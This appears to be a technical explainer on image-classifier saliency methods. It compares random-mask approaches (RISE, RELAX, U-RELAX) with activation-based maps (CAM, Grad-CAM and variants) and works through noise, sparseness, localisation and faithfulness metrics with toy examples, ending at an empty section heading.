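# Random-mask saliency (RISE and RELAX) compared with activation-based maps: noise, sparseness and small objects

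## Saliency maps and the scores used to judge them

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that shows how much each pixel matters to one output of a vision model. Software usually draws it as a heatmap over the photograph, with red for high values and blue for low ones. Researchers use these maps to check whether a model relies on the object it names or on something else in the picture. RISE (2018) and RELAX (2021) build the map by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM and related methods build it from values inside the network. Maps made with random masks can be blotchy and spread out, and how serious a flaw that is depends on what one measures.

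Most of the models in question are image classifiers, neural networks that take in an image and output a class probability between 0 and 1 for each category. The network computes these probabilities from the pixels through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, each layer has many channels, and each channel produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the channel's pattern occurs in the image. The grids get coarser with depth, and the last ones may measure only 7 by 7. Near the end, the network condenses the whole image into one vector, the image's representation. Other software can cluster images by their representations without assigning classes, and many networks now learn representations from unlabelled images.

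A saliency map for a classifier shows which parts of an image affect the probability of a given class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard network, also detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

A representation has no class to explain, so *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) changes the target score, which is the number a map explains. The new score is the cosine similarity between the representations of the full image and a partly hidden copy, which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A pixel matters if hiding it changes the vector's direction. In one of the paper's photographs, which shows one bird behind another, all three networks tested depended on the front bird, but one made little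 use of the bird behind.

### Two ways to build a map

RISE and RELAX simulate the absence of parts of the input and record how the model responds. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 such removal-based methods, including RISE, in *Explaining by Removing*. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they reduce the results to one number per feature. RISE blackens pixels using masks made from coarse grids of random zeros and ones, enlarged to image size. It measures the class probability for each masked copy, then gives each pixel the average probability over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. RISE needs only the model's output, so it works on a network whose internals cannot be inspected.

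Activation-based maps require access to the network's internals. CAM (class activation mapping), Grad-CAM and Score-CAM each take the feature maps of a late layer, multiply each one by a weight, add them up and stretch the sum to image size. They differ in how they get the weights. CAM takes them from the network's final layer. Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, which measure how fast the class probability changes as a feature map changes. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) lay each enlarged feature map over the image as a mask and derive its weight from the resulting probability. Score-CAM therefore also hides parts of the image, but its masks come from the network's feature maps instead of being random.

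### Noise, sparseness, focus and faithfulness

People use words like "noisy", "sharp" and "accurate" loosely to describe these maps, and the words cover at least four properties. Noise is the part of a map that changes when one runs the method again with new random masks. Sparseness is how far the map's total value is concentrated in a few pixels, wherever they are. Focus is the share of the total value that falls inside the object. Faithfulness is how well the map tracks what the model's output depends on, even if a person would have pointed to something else.

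A map can be sparse, focused, free of noise or faithful and still lack one of the other properties. If a photograph has a dog in the middle and the map puts all its value on one corner pixel, the map is as sparse as possible but has no focus. A map that spreads its value evenly over the dog and nowhere else has perfect focus, but it isn't sparse if the dog fills half the picture. Grad-CAM has no noise in this sense because none of its steps are random. A program that painted the same disc in the centre of every image would also have no noise, even though the disc doesn't depend on the model. And if a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map marks the grass and scores badly on focus.

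Wang and colleagues conflate concentration on the object with low noise when they cite the large share of Score-CAM's saliency inside the object's bounding box as further evidence that its maps are less noisy. Smooth background saliency that is identical in every run would lower that share just as random speckle does.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, distinguish sparseness from faithfulness, because an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too complicated to follow. In their two-feature example, the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each put all their weight on one feature, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), is spread equally over both. Averaging is also a standard way to reduce noise, so a cleaner map may well be less sparse.

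The direct way to measure noise is to run the method again and compare the results. Both Petsiuk and colleagues and Wickstrøm and colleagues ran their experiments three times, found small standard deviations, and concluded that the randomness of the masks does little harm. But those deviations are for scores averaged over many images (1,000 in the RELAX experiments), and averaging largely cancels the errors in single maps. Petsiuk and colleagues also show maps with visible background noise, which they attribute partly to using only a sample of the possible masks.

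### Measuring sparseness

Two formulas are in common use. The Gini index takes the absolute values of the map's $d$ pixels, sorts them from smallest to largest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(d)}$, and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is their sum. Higher means sparser. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), which applies the index to explanations of this kind, gives its range as 0 for a map with equal values everywhere to 1 for a map with a single non-zero value. (Strictly the formula gives $1 - 1/d$ in the single-value case, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so the difference is invisible.) If a map is flat over a fraction $q$ of the image and zero elsewhere, the formula works out to $1 - q$. A perfect outline of an object that fills half the picture therefore scores 0.5,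 and a perfect outline of one that fills a hundredth scores 0.99.

Entropy runs the other way, and lower means sparser. One divides each absolute value by the total, so that the shares $P_i$ add up to one, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} P_i \ln P_i.$$

Entropy is 0 for a map with a single non-zero pixel and $\ln d$ for a flat map, about 10.8 for the image size above. Bhatt and colleagues call this quantity complexity. Both entropy and the Gini index are still in use, and *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports them together for the same maps. Neither measure depends on position, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves both unchanged. Adding a constant to the whole map changes both, which matters a good deal for maps whose values never come near zero.

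### Scores that use a human-drawn box

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. For a given category, the highest point of the map counts as a hit if it lies on an annotated object of that category and a miss otherwise. The score is the fraction of hits in each category, averaged over categories, and higher is better. Only the location of the highest pixel counts, so the other 50,175 pixels in a 224 × 224 map don't affect the score as long as their values are lower.

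Two details of the original pointing game matter for small objects. The experimenters widened every target by 15 pixels on each side, to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only 7 pixels across before enlargement. An object of 20 by 20 pixels therefore becomes a target of 50 by 50, over six times the area. They also reported results on a "difficult" subset of images in which the category covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. The subset is needed because large central objects are easy to hit. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, one of the two datasets.

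Wang and colleagues' energy-based pointing game uses the whole map instead of a single point. It divides the sum of the map's values inside the object's box by the sum over the whole image. This ratio is focus, as defined above, and higher is better. A completely flat map scores the fraction of the image that the box covers, so a score well above that baseline for a small object can be no better than a flat map's for a large one. Wang and colleagues excluded images whose object filled more than half the frame.

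Wickstrøm and colleagues use the pointing game and two scores that consider more than a single point but don't sum the whole map. Top-k intersection measures how much the k highest pixels overlap with the annotated region. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's high values that fall inside that region. Higher is better for both. Because a representation has no class, they merge the annotations of all objects in an image into one region.

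Petsiuk and colleagues object to judging maps against human annotations, because a map should show what the model used, which may extend beyond the annotated object. If a model recognises a car partly by the road under it, a correct map includes the road, but a score based on the car's box penalises the map for this. They still report the pointing game, on the understanding that it is meaningful for a model that has learned to rely on objects.

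The objection seems right about faithfulness. Focus is still useful to someone who wants a map to find objects, because it measures whether the map does so. The objection is stronger for representations, because nothing specifies which objects the vector should encode, and the merged region treats them all as equally important.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues propose testing the map on the model itself. To compute the deletion score, one ranks the pixels by their value in the map, blacks out the highest-ranked batch, runs the model again and records the class probability. One repeats this until the whole image is black, plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and takes the area under the curve. If the map gives its highest values to the pixels the model depends on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better.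 The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

In this invented example of deletion in four steps, a photograph of a dog is divided into four equal parts: head, body, grass and sky. Map A ranks them in that order and map B in reverse.

| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
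| Probability of "dog", map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability of "dog", map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

Each step contributes its width, 0.25, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The total is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.3125 for map A and 0.25 × (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.60 + 0.20) = 0.625 for map B, so map A scores better because its total is lower.

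Read from right to left, the second row is also the insertion curve of map A on a black canvas, starting with the head alone (0.40), then head and body (0.80). If the same fill is used throughout, the insertion score of a ranking always equals the deletion score of the reverse ranking, so readers need to know the removal order to interpret a published score. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion score" based on removing the least relevant pixels first, so higher is better.

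Both scores depend only on the rank order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a non-negative map, or adding a constant, doesn't change them, but it generally changes the Gini index and the energy-based pointing game score.

There are a few other faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues keep only the half of the image that the map ranks highest, weighted by the map, and compare its class probability with that of the original image. Average Drop is the mean relative fall in probability (lower is better), and Average Increase is the share of images on which the probability rises (higher is better). Bhatt and colleagues replace random sets of features with a baseline value and correlate the change in output with the sum of the map's values over each set. Wickstrøm and colleagues use monotonicity, a correlation between the map's absolute values and the uncertainty in the classifier's probability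 estimates. Higher is better for both correlations.

### What to put in place of a removed pixel

Deletion and insertion are still the usual tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) calls them widely used and trains a network to produce maps that do well on them. Their weakness is that a deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, and *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that the replacement introduces its own biases. For instance, a black fill hardly changes a pixel that was already dark.

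Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval patch onto a plain grey canvas may make the classifier label it a balloon. For insertion they chose a blurred canvas, which has no sharp edges and which raised the scores of every method they tried. For deletion they kept a constant fill, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Wang and colleagues ran the same two tests but set pixels to zero or one, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the RISE paper.

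The probability may fall during deletion because the evidence has gone, or because the image has become strange to the network. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that networks never learned to interpret images with missing pixels, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that pixel flipping, a test of the same kind as deletion, mixes the two effects. Insertion has a further bias, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), because a more spread-out map adds useful secondary detail to a black canvas sooner and so gets a better score. The paper describes RISE maps as much more spread out than those of its own method. It prefers deletion to insertion for a different reason, which is that insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the original. The paper's tests use pure black, and this choice of value probably affects the score.

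The choice of fill can change which method scores best. On breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, an attention-based method, had the best deletion results, but which of the two ranked first depended on the replacement. The study settled on attention masking, which leaves the removed patches out of the network's computation instead of painting over them. This works only in networks built on attention.

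RISE builds its maps by blacking out regions of the image, so a deletion test that also fills with black largely repeats the operation that produced the map. This may give RISE an advantage over Grad-CAM that would shrink with a different fill.

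## How RISE and RELAX build a map from random masks

The averaging in RISE takes one line of code, and most of the method's design is in the masks. A mask is an image-sized grid of numbers between 0 and 1. When the image is multiplied by the mask, pixels stay unchanged where the mask is 1, dim where it is between 0 and 1, and turn black where it is 0.

### Making the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a keep probability $p$ of 0.5. They make each mask in three steps:

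1. Fill the 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones. Each of the 49 cells gets a 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The borders between visible and hidden cells become gradual.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, up to 32 pixels from the top left corner in each direction.

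A mask cell is nominally 224/7 = 32 pixels wide. The enlarged grid is 256 pixels wide, one nominal cell wider than the image, to leave room for the shift. Its seven cells are therefore about 37 pixels wide each. The shift moves the cell borders from mask to mask, so the finished map isn't tied to one fixed tiling. The gradual borders keep artificial edges out of the masked images and make the finished map smooth.

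Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not hiding each pixel independently, though that would be simpler. Slight changes in pixel values can change a classifier's output widely, and a good estimate would need more samples because there would be $2^{50176}$ possible masks instead of $2^{49}$ possible grids. The second reason is imprecise, because the error of an average depends on how much the scores vary, not on how many masks are possible. But hiding one pixel in 50,176 hardly changes the score, so its effect would be very hard to separate from the effects of all the others.

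Masking each pixel independently also never hides a whole object. About half of a dog's pixels would remain visible in every copy, scattered evenly over its body. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried this kind of masking on a representation, and the map didn't show what the network had used. They also tried removing square blocks of a fixed size, but the right size depended on the objects in the picture.

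### From masks to a map

Write $I$ for the image, $M$ for a random mask, $I \odot M$ for the masked image and $f$ for the model's target score. RISE defines the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(\lambda) = 1].$$

The sum runs over all possible masks $m$. By the definition of conditional probability,

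$$P[M = m \mid M(\lambda) = 1] = \frac{P[M = m,\ M(\lambda) = 1]}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]}.$$

The numerator equals $P[M = m]$ for a mask that shows the pixel and 0 for a mask that hides it, so one can write it as $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$. The denominator is $p$. Substituting both gives

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m].$$

This sum is the expected value of score times mask. Computing it exactly would mean running the model on every possible mask, and even the unshifted grids number $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion. RISE therefore draws $N$ masks at random and takes the average over those:

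$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

RISE runs the model on each masked image, multiplies each mask by the resulting score, adds up the results and divides by $pN$. Petsiuk and colleagues chose $N$ by trial, using 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

The derivation assumes that every pixel is either fully visible or black, but interpolating the grid leaves some pixels partly visible. The sampled formula still works as a weighted average, in which a masked copy that shows a pixel at half brightness counts half as much for that pixel. The average mask value is still $p$, so dividing by $p$ remains correct.

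### Why the background isn't zero

Suppose an object fills exactly one of the 49 cells. The score is 0.9 whenever that cell is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden, whatever happens to the other 48, and $p$ is 0.5. The example ignores the blur and the shift, so each cell is either fully visible or fully black. To see what the averaging does, it is enough to follow the object's cell and one background cell, say a patch of grass, through the four equally likely combinations:

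| Object's cell | Grass cell | Score |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 |
| visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| hidden | visible | 0.1 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 |

The object's cell gets the average of the first two scores, which is 0.9. The grass gets the average of the first and third, (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Every other background cell also gets 0.5, so the map is 0.9 on the object and 0.5 everywhere else.

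The grass gets 0.5 because the object is visible in half of the copies that show the grass. More generally, if the score is $a$ with the object visible and $b$ with it hidden, the object's cell gets $a$ and the background gets $pa + (1-p)b$. The contrast is $(1-p)(a-b)$, or 0.4 here.

This background level varies a lot between real images. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, show one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550. No single threshold separates important from irrelevant pixels in both. Software that stretches the colour scale from a map's lowest value to its highest hides this difference, because blue then marks each map's lowest value.

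Their remedy is to subtract the average score over the masks that hide the pixel. In the toy example, this gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the object and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the background. A pixel can now have a negative value if showing it lowers the score. In one photograph that the model classified as "suit", the area around the necktie was negative. In code, the change only requires replacing the weight $M_i(\lambda)/p$ in the sampled formula with $(M_i(\lambda) - p)/(p(1-p))$.

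A little algebra shows how modest the correction is. With the same masks, the new map equals

$$\frac{S(\lambda) - \bar f}{1-p},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score over all $N$ masked images. That is the RISE map minus one constant, rescaled. Deletion and insertion scores therefore stay the same, but the Gini index and the energy-based pointing game can change a great deal. The speckle in the map stays where it was.

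Covert and colleagues use game theory to identify the same omission in RISE. They compare RISE with the Banzhaf value, which measures a player's contribution to a game as the average outcome of the coalitions that include the player minus the average outcome of those that don't. Here the players are parts of the image and the outcome is the model's score. RISE computes only the first average. At $p = 0.5$, with cells either visible or black, the corrected map of Hatakeyama and colleagues gives exactly the Banzhaf value of each cell.

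### RELAX: a map without a class

RELAX uses the same masks with a different target score. Wickstrøm and colleagues posted it as a preprint in December 2021, and their journal version followed in March 2023. Let $h$ be the representation of the full image and $\bar h_n$ the representation of the copy under mask $M_n$. The score for that copy is the cosine similarity

$$s_n = \frac{\langle h, \bar h_n\rangle}{\|h\|\,\|\bar h_n\|}.$$

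Wickstrøm and colleagues chose this measure partly because many networks that learn from unlabelled images use it in training. It also has no settings to tune, which helps when there are no labels to guide the tuning. If the network's representations have no negative entries, as in their experiments, the similarity lies between 0 and 1.

The importance of a pixel is the expected value of similarity times mask, which they estimate by a sample mean (equation 2 in their paper):

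$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,M(\lambda)\big], \qquad \bar R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n\, M_n(\lambda).$$

Unlike the RISE formula, this one does not divide by $p$. If the similarity in the toy example is 0.9 with the object visible and 0.1 without it, the map is 0.45 on the object and 0.25 elsewhere. Halving every value does not change the order of the pixels, the Gini index or the energy-based pointing game score.

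Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so averaging the similarities in the formula gives the same result as averaging the scaled vectors of the masked copies and taking one dot product with the scaled vector of the full image. A pixel therefore scores high if the representations of the copies that show it point, on average, in nearly the same direction as the representation of the full image.

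Medical image retrieval, for example, uses a vector for each image but no class. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that finds CT scans similar to a given liver scan by comparing their representations, and applies RELAX to it with 3,000 masks per image. A network trained only on everyday photographs based its representation of one scan mainly on the spine and ribs, and two of the five scans it retrieved contained no liver. After training on CT scans, the network relied more on the liver. In one case, though, all five retrieved scans contained a liver, but the maps showed that the network had relied on the kidneys. Checking only the retrieved images would have missed this.

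### Uncertainty and U-RELAX

RELAX also produces a second map, which shows how uncertain the importance of each pixel is. If the similarity varies a lot among the copies that show a pixel, then the pixel's importance depends heavily on what else is visible, and Wickstrøm and colleagues regard it as less trustworthy. They define the uncertainty as a variance and estimate it from the samples:

$$U(\lambda) = \mathrm{Var}\big[s\,M(\lambda)\big], \qquad \bar U(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s_n - \bar R(\lambda)\big)^2 M_n(\lambda).$$

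More masks reduce the noise but not this uncertainty, because the similarity varies from mask to mask no matter how many are drawn.

U-RELAX uses the second map to filter the first. It keeps a pixel's importance if the uncertainty is below a threshold $\epsilon$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$\bar R'(\lambda) = \begin{cases}\bar R(\lambda) & \text{if } \bar U(\lambda) < \epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

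The threshold is the mean or median uncertainty over the image, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. After trying several values, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the median with $\gamma = 1$. This sets half the pixels to zero in every image, regardless of the object's size. In their photograph of two birds, the filter removed the bird in the background.

### The one-pass algorithm

The formula for $\bar U$ contains $\bar R$, so one has to finish the importance map before starting on the uncertainty. To avoid going through the masks twice, Wickstrøm and colleagues use an algorithm that updates both maps after every mask. For each pixel it stores the importance $R$, a running sum of squares $U$ and the sum $W$ of the mask values so far. $R$ and $U$ start at zero, and $W$ starts at a tiny positive number to prevent division by zero. For each new mask, the algorithm

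1. adds the mask value $M_n$ to $W$,
2. changes the importance from $R_{\text{old}}$ to $R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + M_n\,(s_n - R_{\text{old}})/W$,
3. adds $M_n\,(s_n - R_{\text{new}})(s_n - R_{\text{old}})$ to $U$.

At the end it returns $R$ as the importance and $U/(W-1)$ as the uncertainty.

For example, a pixel might be visible in the first mask, hidden in the second and visible in the third, with similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. After the first mask, $R$ is 0.8. The second mask changes nothing because $M_n$ is zero there. The third moves $R$ to 0.8 + (0.6 − 0.8)/2 = 0.7 and adds (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.02 to $U$. The final $R$ is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, and the uncertainty is their sample variance, 0.02.

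The one-pass algorithm divides by the summed mask values at each pixel, while equation 2 divides by the number of masks. In the three-mask example, equation 2 gives (0.8 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.47. Dividing by the summed masks changes the scale and also corrects for chance differences in how often each pixel is visible. If the similarity were the same for every mask, equation 2 would still give higher values to pixels that happened to be visible in more of the $N$ masks, while the one-pass algorithm would give every pixel the same value. The published RISE formula divides by the expected count, $pN$, so it has the same weakness as equation 2.

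The difference matters more for the uncertainty. These are the values for the toy example with many masks:

| | Object's cell | Every other cell |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, equation 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Importance, one-pass | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty, as defined | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Uncertainty, two-pass estimate | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty, one-pass | 0 | 0.16 |

The similarity is 0.9 in every copy that shows the object, so the object's uncertainty should be zero. Only the one-pass algorithm gives that result. Under the definition, the object is the most uncertain cell, because the product of similarity and mask is 0.9 when the cell is visible and 0 when it is hidden. With a threshold at the mean, U-RELAX would then remove the object and keep the background.

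Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the one-pass and two-pass versions on 50 images and found very small differences in both maps. Under the printed equations, however, the importance values should differ by a factor of about two, so their two-pass code probably also divides by the summed masks. They ran all their main experiments with the one-pass version, so their published results follow the algorithm. Someone who programs RELAX from the equations will get different uncertainty maps and a different U-RELAX.

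### What a map costs

Each mask requires one forward pass, a single run of the model from image to output. A RISE map for ResNet50 takes 8,000 forward passes. RELAX uses 3,000 masks to keep the sampling error low, so it takes 3,001 passes, including one for the full image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

RISE needs a lot of computation, even compared with other methods that hide parts of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues compared it with a sliding window, which hides one 64 by 64 square at a time and moves in steps of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the frame, it has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, so the method needs about an eighteenth as many model runs as RISE. They also ran LIME with 1,000 samples. LIME removes random segments from copies of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They acknowledge that RISE is computationally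 heavy and suggest choosing masks more cleverly as future work.

Testing RELAX on 1,000 images takes 3 million forward passes for each network, dataset and repetition. The masks are independent, so a graphics card can process them in large batches, and the same set can be reused for every image. A classifier also returns probabilities for all its classes in each pass, so the passes used for the "sheep" map can produce the "cow" map with almost no extra computation.

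Wickstrøm and colleagues say the one-pass algorithm takes half the computation of the two-pass version, which is right if the second pass runs the network again. But a program that stored the 3,000 similarities and kept or regenerated the masks could compute the uncertainty without more forward passes, so the one-pass algorithm saves less than it might seem.

### What the black-box property buys

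In return for the extra computation, random masking needs no gradients or choice of layer. It also works on any architecture, whereas CAM works only on networks that average each feature map into a single number just before the final layer.

The target score can be any number the model assigns to an image. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a captioning model by using the probability of the next word, given the words before it, as the score. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", a word the caption doesn't contain.

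RELAX doesn't require a neural network. Wickstrøm and colleagues used it to explain HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), an older hand-designed method that describes an image by the directions of its edges. In a photograph of a cat on a staircase, RELAX showed that HOG relied heavily on a cord running along the stairs, while two neural networks relied mainly on the cat. Wickstrøm and colleagues also applied RELAX to a clustering system that merges two versions of the same image into one representation, using a separate mask for each version.

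RELAX needs the representation itself, which a commercial service that returns only class labels won't provide. Someone also has to decide which vector counts as the representation, which is a milder form of the choice of layer. The liver study used the output of the network's average pooling layer.

Hatakeyama and colleagues expect methods based on input and output to be more faithful than gradient-based ones. They cite experiments in which some gradient-based maps hardly depended on the classifier's weights, and others in which researchers manipulated the maps without regard to the classifier's output. These results are a reason to distrust those particular maps, but they don't establish whether RISE is faithful, since RISE measures how the model responds to half-blackened pictures, which it may treat differently from ordinary ones.

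Wickstrøm and colleagues tested how much the black fill matters by filling hidden regions with random noise that matched the dataset's average brightness and spread. None of their localisation scores changed by more than about three percentage points, and black did slightly better overall. But those scores measure agreement with annotated objects, so they can't show which fill gives the more faithful map.

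The user still has to choose the grid, the keep probability and the number of masks. The 7 by 7 grid is for images of 224 by 224 pixels, where each cell is 32 pixels wide. On an image with twice the width and height, the cells would be 64 pixels wide, and keeping them at 32 would require a 14 by 14 grid, which has four times as many cells.

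## How activation-based methods build a map

Let $A^k$ be the feature map of channel $k$ in one chosen layer, and let $\alpha_k^c$ be a weight for how much that channel matters to class $c$. Most activation-based methods compute

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

and enlarge the result to image size. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A position gets a high value if channels with large positive weights are active there.

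### Four ways to weight the channels

CAM comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). In the networks it requires, every class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the final feature maps. (The class score is the raw value that the network's last step converts into a probability.) CAM reuses the weights $w_k^c$ of that sum. On a grid with $Z$ positions, swapping the order of summation gives

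$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The bracket on the right is the CAM value at position $(i,j)$, so the class score is exactly the average of the map. This holds for the original definition, which has no ReLU and omits a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. Few saliency maps have such a direct link to the output. However, networks with a different architecture need rebuilding. For VGG16 and AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers, added a new one and retrained, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

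Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set the weight of a channel to the average gradient of the class score over the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In a network built for CAM, every gradient in channel $k$ equals $w_k^c/Z$, so Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. Grad-CAM's backward pass only has to go through the layers after the chosen one. The target can be any output that has a gradient, such as the score of a word in a caption.

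Ablation-CAM (2020) replaces the gradient with the relative drop in the class score when one channel is set to zero, $\alpha_k^c = (y^c - y^c_{-k})/y^c$, where $y^c_{-k}$ is the score without channel $k$. To measure each drop, it runs the rest of the network again, which takes one partial forward pass per channel.

Eigen-CAM (2020) uses no class score, so, like RELAX, it works on networks without a classifier. It treats the values of all channels at each grid position as a vector, finds the direction that accounts for most of the size of these vectors (their first principal component), and maps how far each vector extends in that direction. This only locates the dominant pattern of activity and doesn't test what the representation depends on, as RELAX does.

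### An example with two feature maps

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 responds to dog faces and channel 2 to cat fur, and the photograph has a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom right. The feature maps are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the gradients of the "dog" score are

$$G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.2\\-0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

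The average gradients are 0.5 and −0.2, and these are the Grad-CAM weights. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\-0.2&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros. Enlarging the grid fills in the pixels between the four values, so a pixel halfway between the two top cells gets 1.4.

Suppose the "dog" score is 5, and removing channel 1 lowers it to 2 while removing channel 2 raises it to 6. Ablation-CAM then gives the two channels weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Eigen-CAM uses only the feature maps.

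| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right (cat) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Eigen-CAM gives the same map if the user asks about "cat", because the dog's channel is the more active one.

The ReLU substantially improves localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and measured localisation error, the share of images on which the predicted class was wrong or the box overlapped too little with the annotated one. Removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%, which they attribute to negative values on objects of other classes. The ReLU also allows the background to be exactly zero, whereas the background of a RISE map is positive.

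### Smooth and repeatable, but coarse

These maps are computed without a random step, so they have no noise in the sense defined above, but papers about the methods often use the word differently. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) calls Grad-CAM maps noisy because they can have high values on the background. Those values are the same in every run, so averaging over runs doesn't reduce them.

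The maps look smooth because they contain very few computed values. ResNet50 halves the width and height of its grid five times, so a 224 by 224 pixel image ends up as a 7 by 7 grid in the last convolutional layer, with 49 values for 50,176 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation produces 99.9% of such a map.

Grad-CAM's map of ResNet50 and RISE's default masks both have a 7 by 7 grid, so both methods have a nominal resolution of 32 pixels. A smooth Grad-CAM map therefore doesn't contain finer detail than a speckled RISE map. Bilinear interpolation never creates a value higher than those it interpolates between, so the peak of the enlarged Grad-CAM map always lies at one of the 49 grid positions, about 32 pixels apart. RISE shifts its masks at random, so with enough masks its peak can fall between those positions.

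Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a 32-pixel window of the image, but each value in a deep layer depends on a much larger area. High activity in a cell can therefore reflect something next to its window.

A finer grid seems to improve localisation. Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7 by 7, with a version they had shortened to get a 14 by 14 grid. The localisation error, counting any of the top five predicted classes, fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the shortened network was slightly worse at classification. They attribute the original's higher error to its low resolution. The shortened network also had an extra layer and further training, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

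### Where activation-based maps go wrong

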